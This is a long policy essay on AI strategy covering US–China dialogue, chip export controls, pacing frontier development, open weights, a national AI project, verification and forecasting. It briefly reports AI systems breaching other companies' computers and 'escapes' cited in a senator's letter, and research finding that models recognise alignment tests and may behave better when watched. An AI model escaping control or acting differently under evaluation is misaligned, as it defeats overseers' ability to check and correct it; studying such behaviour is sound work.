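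Talks may produce statements without changing what either government does. Brookings' roadmap warns of a "ritual airing of grievances". For ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, veterans of official US–China dialogues and people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety rated 12 possible topics. Both groups mostly thought that cooperation would be valuable, but the veterans of official dialogues gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is hard to know whether that changed anyone's conduct, since neither country is known to have planned otherwise.

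A 2015 agreement on hacking is a better test. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies, after Washington signalled that it was considering sanctions. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A specific promise backed by the threat of sanctions may have reduced hacking for a while, but this is weak evidence that talks work without such a threat.

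The reply to the sceptics is that an incident channel can be useful without restraining anyone. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* helped even though neither side gave up any weapons. If the aim is to prevent a misunderstanding, the hours the ambassador spent waiting in 2001 are more relevant than the broken promises the sceptics cite.

Talks may also leak useful knowledge. A detailed account of how to test a model for hacking ability could help a rival train a model that is better at hacking. *Topics for Track IIs*, an IAPS brief on this problem, suggests subjects that carry less risk. For example, experts can compare how they would classify an incident without describing how anyone trained a model. The risk is probably greatest when enthusiastic researchers meet informally, so organisers should agree on limits beforehand. Chow's former officials saw information as a reason to talk, and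 Chinese officials can presumably reason the same way about what they would learn from Americans.

Talks might also lend legitimacy to a rival, or to a rival's story about AI. In September Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. Yet within weeks both governments agreed to the incident channel. Washington kept restricting chips, so talking to Beijing didn't oblige it to stop competing. Anyone who thinks the coalition must refuse all dealings with Beijing will still see the channel as a concession, but Anthropic's coalition plan leaves room for safety talks.

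The objection about crowding out firmer measures is more serious. Trump agreed to the alert system in September while saying that he was reluctant to add guardrails, so the agreement did not require him to give up anything he wanted to keep. Britain will put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the Manchester Compact turns out weak or late, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an effective international agreement nor a domestic AI law. A domestic law needs no other country's consent, so ministers could avoid this by drafting one now and including a right for AISI to see new models.

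## Goals that help some strategies and harm others

Some people in the field are working towards goals that others are working to prevent. Five of these goals come up often: widening America's lead over China, slowing frontier development, publishing model weights, merging development into one government-backed project, and speeding up the use of AI in safety research and defence. They divide the field more deeply than goals such as stronger security at AI laboratories or an emergency line to Beijing, which hardly anyone campaigns against. People who doubt those goals mostly think they will achieve too little.

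### Widening the lead over China

Export control is the main tool for widening the lead. Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China. A wider lead is the core of the coalition plan, and Anthropic is its best-known supporter among the laboratories. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, adds that a lead gives a country time to build defences and strengthens the American position in negotiations. A country eight months ahead could spend several of those months fixing a dangerous model and still be first.

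If the strategy is to keep a balance among many actors, the same lead is a threat that rivals might respond to with sabotage. The lead also worries supporters of a halt, because they need China to sign on and China has little reason to freeze a race while it is behind.

The controls seem to have held back Chinese chipmaking. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about six million. Huawei's main chip is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power it produces is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because it can't buy the machines that print the densest circuits. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much fast memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would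 reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

The gap also shows in the size of individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

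Chinese companies, however, have more compute than Chinese factories can supply. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much compute as China but has access to only about ten times as much, because China also buys, rents and smuggles American chips. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled chips. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) considers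 that number the most important thing for Congress to find out, and Huang didn't provide it.

The effect on models is much smaller than on chips. Ten times the compute has given American laboratories a lead of about eight months, according to Fist and colleagues. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, similarly estimates that seven times the compute has given them a lead of six to nine months. One reason is that training a model to a given ability takes less compute over time. If the amount needed falls tenfold each year, as Fist and colleagues think it may, a company with a tenth of the compute is only about a year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind, provided it knows the same methods.

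Fist and colleagues think the lead could grow to more than two years, which looks optimistic given their figures. They put the current lead at eight months, with about seven more from stopping distillation and "several" more from tighter chip controls. The total reaches two years only if "several" means at least nine or easier construction at home makes up the difference.

Critics also say that the controls will backfire. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's argument that they could give Huawei a protected market. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) predict that the controls will speed up the development of domestic alternatives. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the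 controls began. None of the three is neutral, since Nvidia wants to sell chips, *Global Times* is state media, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

Supporters and opponents of export controls could both be right, but about different periods. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. The higher price holds them back now, but it also attracts investment in Chinese chipmaking. For the period up to 2030, the evidence favours the controls. Someone who expects the decisive years to come later has less reason to support them.

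People disagree most about what the leader would do with the time. A 24-month lead is very valuable if alignment needs another 18 months of work and Washington uses the lead to do it, but nearly useless if alignment needs ten years or the companies just race each other. Fist and colleagues call a longer lead "low-regret", but their five tests for such a policy don't cover how Beijing would respond to falling further behind.

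### Slowing frontier development

Proposals to slow AI development range from an outright ban to a request for better ways to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed its statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reprinted it.

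In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence, outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the magazine *Reason*, objects that the ban would cover systems people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. According to Transformer, the draft SAFE AI Act would instead let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of these proposals is law.

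In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories don't agree with each other, so their joint request doesn't show that they would slow down at the same time.

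Slowing AI development helps a strategy of halting it, and helps any strategy if alignment is hard and companies are already losing control of their models. In an August letter to three company heads, Sanders (2026) cited OpenAI's breach of another company's computers and similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made the same case in a September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the laboratories to work together on it.

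Under a coalition plan, a slowdown does harm if only the careful side slows, and US law doesn't bind Chinese labs. Hal Brands argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a government considering a pause also has to get serious about Chinese restraint. A statement by frontier lab employees, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concedes that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

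Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its standard name, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. They agree to slow, but if one detects the other cheating in time, both go back to racing and score 1. If the chance of detection is *p*, a cheater's expected score is 4 − 3*p*, which is higher than the 3 for complying when *p* is below one third. If inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the expected score from cheating is 3.4 and the agreement will probably fail.

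One side can still reasonably slow down alone for about as long as its lead lasts, so the lead that some supporters of a halt dislike could also make a pause possible. Rivals who copy the leader through distillation have less to copy when it slows, which helps a little. But an eight-month pause does little if the problem takes five years to solve.

Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Their version would set danger thresholds in advance, then pay companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest research to safety work once a model crossed one. This would lose fewer benefits than a ban, but it needs checks that don't yet work and time to set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if progress is very fast, the limits could arrive after the models they were meant to restrain. The Center for American Progress' *The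 U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that negotiators raise the subject at September's dialogue with China, which would at least show whether Beijing was interested.

### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and some supporters of a balance of power favor open release for this reason. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, argued in 2024 that open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and Nvidia led a recent letter that defends open weights as good for science. Researchers can study such a model without asking its developer, and a small country can run it without fearing that the US government will cut off access.

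That fear has some basis. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Releasing model weights openly undermines a halt, which can't work if anyone can keep improving a downloaded model. It also undermines a coalition's attempt to keep its lead, because rivals get the model free. Anthropic's main objection to open release is misuse. It cites a test by the American government's AI centre in which DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

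Export law can do little about weights that are already public. American rules generally exempt published information, and officials can't order millions of people to delete a file. Khawam concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the decision to publish, which American law can restrict in the United States but not in China. Another is the supply of chips. Fist and colleagues report that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. Limits on renting chips could therefore delay the next model.

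Whether open release is a good idea depends mostly on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. If hospitals and software makers can fix their weaknesses before criminals use the model to exploit them, open release spreads power with tolerable harm. Otherwise, it lets more people carry out damaging attacks. The decision also depends on how soon rivals will match the model. If an American company withholds a model that its open-weight rivals will match in a few months, defenders gain only those months, though that may be enough time to fix the worst flaws.

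### One government-backed project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that year in *Situational Awareness* that the government would have to take charge because a start-up can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies. Under a coalition plan, merging the laboratories would end the race between American companies, and one set of weights is easier to guard than five. A single project could also make a halt easier, since one decision would stop it.

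Under a strategy that relies on a balance of power, a Manhattan Project for AI looks like the bid for dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. They opposed such a project because China would notice it and respond. The project would also put the most powerful technology in the world under one chain of command.

Merging laboratories into one project could lower or raise the total risk, depending on how much it increases the chance of a power grab. Suppose, roughly, that each of five laboratories has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophic accident, so the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent, and that a single merged project has a 2 per cent chance. If the merger raised the yearly chance of a power grab from 1 to 5 per cent, the combined risk would fall from about 11 to 7 per cent, but if it raised that chance to 10 per cent, the combined risk would rise to 12.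 Nobody can estimate the risk of a power grab well enough to choose between 5 and 10 per cent.

The result also depends on who belongs to the project. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas distinguishes a "partisan" approach, which picks a champion and helps it win, from a "coalitional" one, which creates a joint programme to avoid a race and share the benefits. Maas notes that actions that tie people to one side can hinder a joint programme. An American project that excludes China could do this, even though it and a joint programme are both called centralisation. People who most fear a Chinese victory tend to accept the national project, while those who fear their own government more want neither project unless outsiders can inspect it.

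### AI for safety research and defence

Supporters of nearly every plan want AI to do some protective work. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security flaws in one month than they had in all of 2025. Fist and colleagues propose "Operation Patchlight", a three-year national effort that would use frontier models to repair open-source software before attackers exploit it. They also want AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into a programming language that rules out whole classes of error. They expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which leaves little time for this work.

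Supporters of a halt have reason to object to using AI for safety work, because it depends on building and running the models they want to prevent. MIRI's researchers have long argued that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't reliably check its answers. Proponents reply that the models will exist anyway, so someone should use them on the right problems. This argument is persuasive for repairing software, where a fix either works or doesn't, but much weaker for alignment, where a wrong answer might look right until it was too late.

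Using AI to speed up research doesn't help if it speeds up safety research and dangerous models equally. Suppose safety research needs four more years and dangerous models are three years away. If AI triples the pace of both, safety research takes 16 months and the dangerous models still arrive first, in 12. If AI triples the pace of safety research alone, that research finishes 20 months before the models arrive. A laboratory that describes its automated research as safety work should therefore be able to show that the same methods aren't improving its next model just as quickly.

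How much AI helps defenders depends on the field. Fist and colleagues think it helps attackers more than defenders in biology, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and clean indoor air. They therefore recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, early warning of new diseases and reserves of respirators, most of which depend very little on better models.

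### Five questions behind the disputes

| Question | Goals it can turn from good to bad | How the answer changes them |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | The lead, slowing, AI for safety research | If it takes a year or two, a lead can cover the time and AI can help. If it takes decades, the lead runs out, AI may give wrong answers that nobody catches, and slowing looks much better. |
| How fast will progress be? | The lead, slowing | If it is fast, a few months' lead decides more, which makes a race more tempting and more dangerous. If it is gradual, people can adapt and a slowdown may mostly delay benefits. |
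| Would rivals keep an agreement? | The lead, slowing, a single project | If so, a joint slowdown works and a national dash would spoil it. If not, slowing gives the lead away. |
| Does attack outpace defence? | Open release, AI for defence | If it does, published weights arm attackers, and research meant for defenders may help attackers more. |
| Which concentration of power is most dangerous? | The lead, open release, a single project | Fear of Beijing favours a lead. Fear of Washington counts against a national project. Fear of a few companies favours open release. |

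The value of the lead depends on four of the five questions, so two people can oppose it for unrelated reasons and disagree about everything else. The value of open release depends mainly on two. One of these, the contest between attack and defence, is the easiest of the five to measure, because testers can count the flaws a model finds and time how long people take to fix them. If governments ever sign an agreement, evidence about whether rivals will keep it will come slowly. The question about power is partly about values, so no experiment will settle it.

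Maas's own tentative position, from the early 2020s, doesn't require answering every question. By default, Maas would support a mix of approaches that provide information or keep options open. If alignment looked nearly hopeless, Maas would switch to trying to delay or prevent AGI. If very little time remained but alignment looked fairly promising, Maas would focus on policies made for advanced AI and on getting the first AGI right.

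### Acting when the sign is uncertain

A funder can start by working out how confident they must be that a goal will help before they support it. Suppose publishing a model would do 3 units of good if defenders can keep up and 6 units of harm if they can't. Publishing it has a positive expected value only if the chance that they can keep up is above two thirds. A funder who can't tell whether the chance is that high should look for a version of the goal that would do less harm if defenders can't keep up.

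Attaching conditions to a goal can help if they bear on the disputed question. An official who doubts that companies would use a longer lead well could back tighter chip controls together with a requirement that they test models before release. The 25 per cent payment on H200 sales is also a condition, but it raises money without changing what anyone does with the chips.

Reversible versions of these goals are usually safer. A government that withholds chips can sell them later, but it can't recall the ones it has sold. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of the year, would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months rather than permanently. A developer can offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights a year later, when attackers will probably have something as good. Waiting also has drawbacks, since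 a Chinese chip industry that grew up behind export controls won't disappear when they end.

A safeguard can address a specific danger that a goal creates. A country that widens its lead alarms its rival, so it has more need of a channel for communicating with that rival about incidents. A national project would need inspectors who answer to the legislature and can examine the project's records. Neither safeguard makes its goal good for everyone, but each reduces the harm if the goal's supporters are wrong.

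Sometimes it is better not to pursue the goal. Governments, Nvidia and the AI companies already push for different chip controls, so a small foundation would change little, and two foundations on opposite sides might only cancel each other out. Fist and colleagues cite an optimistic count of barely 50 people worldwide working on verification technology. A foundation that can't decide between a lead and a slowdown could fund more people to do that work.

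## How the goals depend on one another and how to tell when they are met

More verification engineers would achieve little if no official could interpret what their equipment recorded. If a data centre draws more power than its declared work needs, the cause might be a secret training run, an old cooling system or a faulty sensor. An official who can't tell these apart may accuse an innocent operator or accept a false explanation.

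Winter and Bullock describe a similar problem inside the United States. They want detailed, confidential reports on frontier models to go to a federal agency because state governments generally can't process them securely or use them well. They add that an agency learns to handle such information through practice, so one that starts only when the danger is undeniable will handle it badly. This is a reason to run small trial inspections early, even with imperfect tools.

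Inspections also depend on security, because an inspector from a rival country might be a spy. If each visit carried a 3 per cent chance of leaking a model's weights, ten visits a year would carry about a 26 per cent chance, and most governments would refuse inspections. If better protection cut the chance per visit to 0.3 per cent, the yearly chance would be about 3 per cent. But a sealed data centre would keep out honest inspectors too, so engineers need to plan for both security and inspection from the start.

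Government testers also depend on security. They hold unreleased models with the safeguards off, and a developer has good reason not to give such a model to an agency that might let it leak. A warning from the testers is also less useful if the weights have already leaked. Winter and Bullock point out that a developer with secure weights can delay a release until safeguards are ready, but can't stop someone who has stolen the weights from using the model before then.

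Incident warnings have to go to people who can judge them. Suppose a US–China channel carries 100 warnings a year, five of them about real emergencies. An office that recognises 90 per cent of the emergencies and mistakes 10 per cent of the other warnings for emergencies would pass about 14 warnings to national leaders, and roughly a third of those would be real. An office with no technical staff would have to guess or pass on all 100, and leaders would soon stop paying attention.

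### Secrecy against openness

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic redacted some of the material. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but the redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking a conclusion that matters to everyone.

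OpenAI took a different approach that month when Pachocki (2026) published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki accepted that publishing the record would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

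A rival couldn't copy a model from either curve. Companies can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and openness by publishing results while protecting the weights and methods behind them. Some conflict remains, because a rival can use the results to judge how far behind it is, and may cut safety work to get ahead if the gap is small.

A classified testing body and a public one compete for the same few specialists and the same early access to models. The classified body can use intelligence about real attackers, while the public one can convince voters and foreign governments.

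There is also good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since publishing them would probably make them easier for models to recognise. A model that knows it is taking an alignment test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait.

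A public institute could publish its test results immediately but withhold each test until it has a replacement. Outsiders could then judge the quality of old tests without helping new models pass the current ones. Intelligence agencies could lend the institute staff with security clearance for the few tests that need secret information. This would take fewer specialists than staffing two complete institutions.

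### All together, or each alone?

These links give some support to the Centre for Future Generations' claim that its twenty options for Europe work only as a system. In one of its better examples, the "CERN for AI" couldn't train its own frontier models without the computing power that special compute zones are meant to attract. In another, European AI companies can't become partners the world depends on if a fragmented market drives them abroad before they grow.

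But its report also calls the options "suggestions, not prescriptions" and says that priorities are likely to vary between governments and that the EU and its member states can carry out some options independently to some extent. Some options also depend less on each other than the CERN depends on computing power. For example, research on AI safety is useful whether or not Europe unifies its capital markets.

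Each of the four main goals in AI strategy also has some value without the others. Britain's AISI found flaws in unreleased models even though it had no treaty to enforce. Better security keeps out criminals even without inspections. The Washington–Moscow hotline helped in 1967 while the arms race continued. Verification has the least value alone, because most of its tools are useful only when there is a rule to check.

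The complete system deserves more weight the more likely governments are to finish it. In a hypothetical example, each of the four goals is worth 1 unit alone, and achieving all four makes possible an agreement worth another 10. If each goal has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the goals themselves are worth 2 units on average and the agreement adds only 10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the goals are worth 3.6 units on average and the agreement adds about 6.6. Someone who expects half the programme to fail should therefore start with goals worth having alone, while a government confident of delivering everything has more reason to follow the Centre's advice.

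### What would count as success

The inputs to a goal are easier to count than its results. Winter and Bullock note that two British governments made hiring researchers from frontier laboratories a performance indicator for AISI. That is a sensible target, but it measures hiring, not research findings. Promises are even weaker evidence of progress. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments in September 2026. The signatures don't show whether any of the companies became safer.

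The results in this table are illustrations, not official targets.

| Goal | Inputs | Results that would show progress |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government | Budget, number of testers | In a blind trial, testers flag the models with a hidden dangerous ability and clear the harmless ones. Later, a developer delays a real release because of their finding. |
| Protected weights and data centres | Spending, security certificates | A skilled team imitating a hostile state spends six months trying to copy the weights, and the company stops it. |
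| Verification | Grants, devices built | Two rivals complete a trial inspection. The inspectors find a violation that the host planted, and the host confirms that no secrets leaked. |
| Trusted channels | Meetings, joint statements | In an unannounced drill at night, a warning reaches somebody who can stop a runaway AI agent within an hour. |

Even these results need careful reading. Testers could catch every dangerous model by flagging every model, so the organisers have to count false alarms as well. Even if each attack had a 26 per cent chance of success, a company would repel ten independent attacks about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A trial inspection at a declared site provides no evidence about hidden ones. A drill shows that the phone works, but China might still refuse to answer during a quarrel over Taiwan.

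Certificates can give companies a reason to install the required protections. Winter and Bullock suggest making federal contracts depend on meeting voluntary security standards, as the Defense Department already does with its cybersecurity certification programme. Someone would still have to attack the protections to find out whether they work.

### How a company can meet the target and miss the aim

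Pachocki has proposed one of the more concrete ways to tie AI progress to safety milestones. As Kaplan describes it, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

But a limit on loss could hold while models became much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that stage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years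 apart. A limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two models.

Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or to use the time to find better training methods. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on the data and on how each company divides text into tokens. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, and Pachocki never proposed using it alone.

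The other goals have the same weakness. An agency can meet its hiring target with specialists who never see an unreleased model, and a company can defend the servers it shows to a test team while a forgotten copy of the weights sits elsewhere. It helps to use several measures that are hard to satisfy with the same trick, and to let outsiders choose the test. Lorica would track AI's share of model development, and whether people's ability to monitor the models is improving.

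### Lead times and the pace of AI

Some of this work takes months and some takes years. The dates below assume that the work starts in December 2026 with nothing already in place.

| Work | Published estimate | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| A new hacking test like AISI's Zero Energy | Five months | May 2027 |
| RAND's most urgent security measures | About a year | End of 2027 |
| Monitoring equipment for data centres | One to two years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
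| Protecting weights from the strongest states | About five years | End of 2031 |
| Institutions able to govern very powerful AI | "Years", from Winter and Bullock | No date given |

Companies have already started on security, so they may finish that work sooner than the table suggests. The estimates could also be too optimistic, because a working device may still need a hostile government's approval.

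AI progress may be speeding up in the meantime. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that pretraining loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean AI itself is improving seven times as fast. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, so the old rate for loss understates how quickly its models were improving. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve could come from the way OpenAI measured loss, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

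Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. To allow for this, a rough average over the two slow years and the nine fast months up to November gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, still more than two and a half times the old rate. But the old rate also includes the slow years, so the real acceleration could be smaller.

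METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled is easier to use, although people disagree about what caused the doubling. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with AI research. The blogger nostalgebraist replies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, planners should expect a faster but fairly steady pace. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, the pace could keep rising, which would put a five-year plan at much greater risk.

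Forecasting records give planners another reason to allow for an early arrival. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, and it did so in April. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

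Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. A model's abilities can therefore arrive much sooner than its effects on ordinary life. Security teams and government testers have to keep up with the abilities, while officials dealing with unemployment may have more time.

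### What to start when time may be short

The sooner the decisive period is likely to begin, the greater the advantage of quick projects. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that it begins, a one-year project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time and a five-year project about 33 per cent, so the longer project has to do about 2.4 times as much good to be equally worthwhile. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, the chances of finishing in time fall to 50 and 3 per cent, and the longer project has to do 16 times as much good.

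Long projects look better if they produce something useful along the way. A company can cut the number of people with access to its weights this year, then add defences against attacks by states later. Governments can start a chip registry and reward whistleblowers while engineers develop monitoring devices. For expertise, Winter and Bullock propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists whom the US government could call on in an emergency. The corps could be ready long before a full institute. An incident channel can start with a named office and regular drills, and agreed definitions can come later.

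Other projects produce little until they are nearly complete. A data centre that needs special construction to resist the strongest states can't protect anything while it is half built. A treaty device is of little use until both sides trust it. People who expect very powerful AI within two years have little reason to start such projects unless they also expect somebody to slow AI development.

Amodei (2026) now argues for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. In the example above, cutting the yearly chance from 50 to 20 per cent would raise a five-year project's chance of finishing in time from 3 to 33 per cent. But a two-year slowdown would be too short to start and finish the project, so most of the work would have to be under way before the slowdown began.
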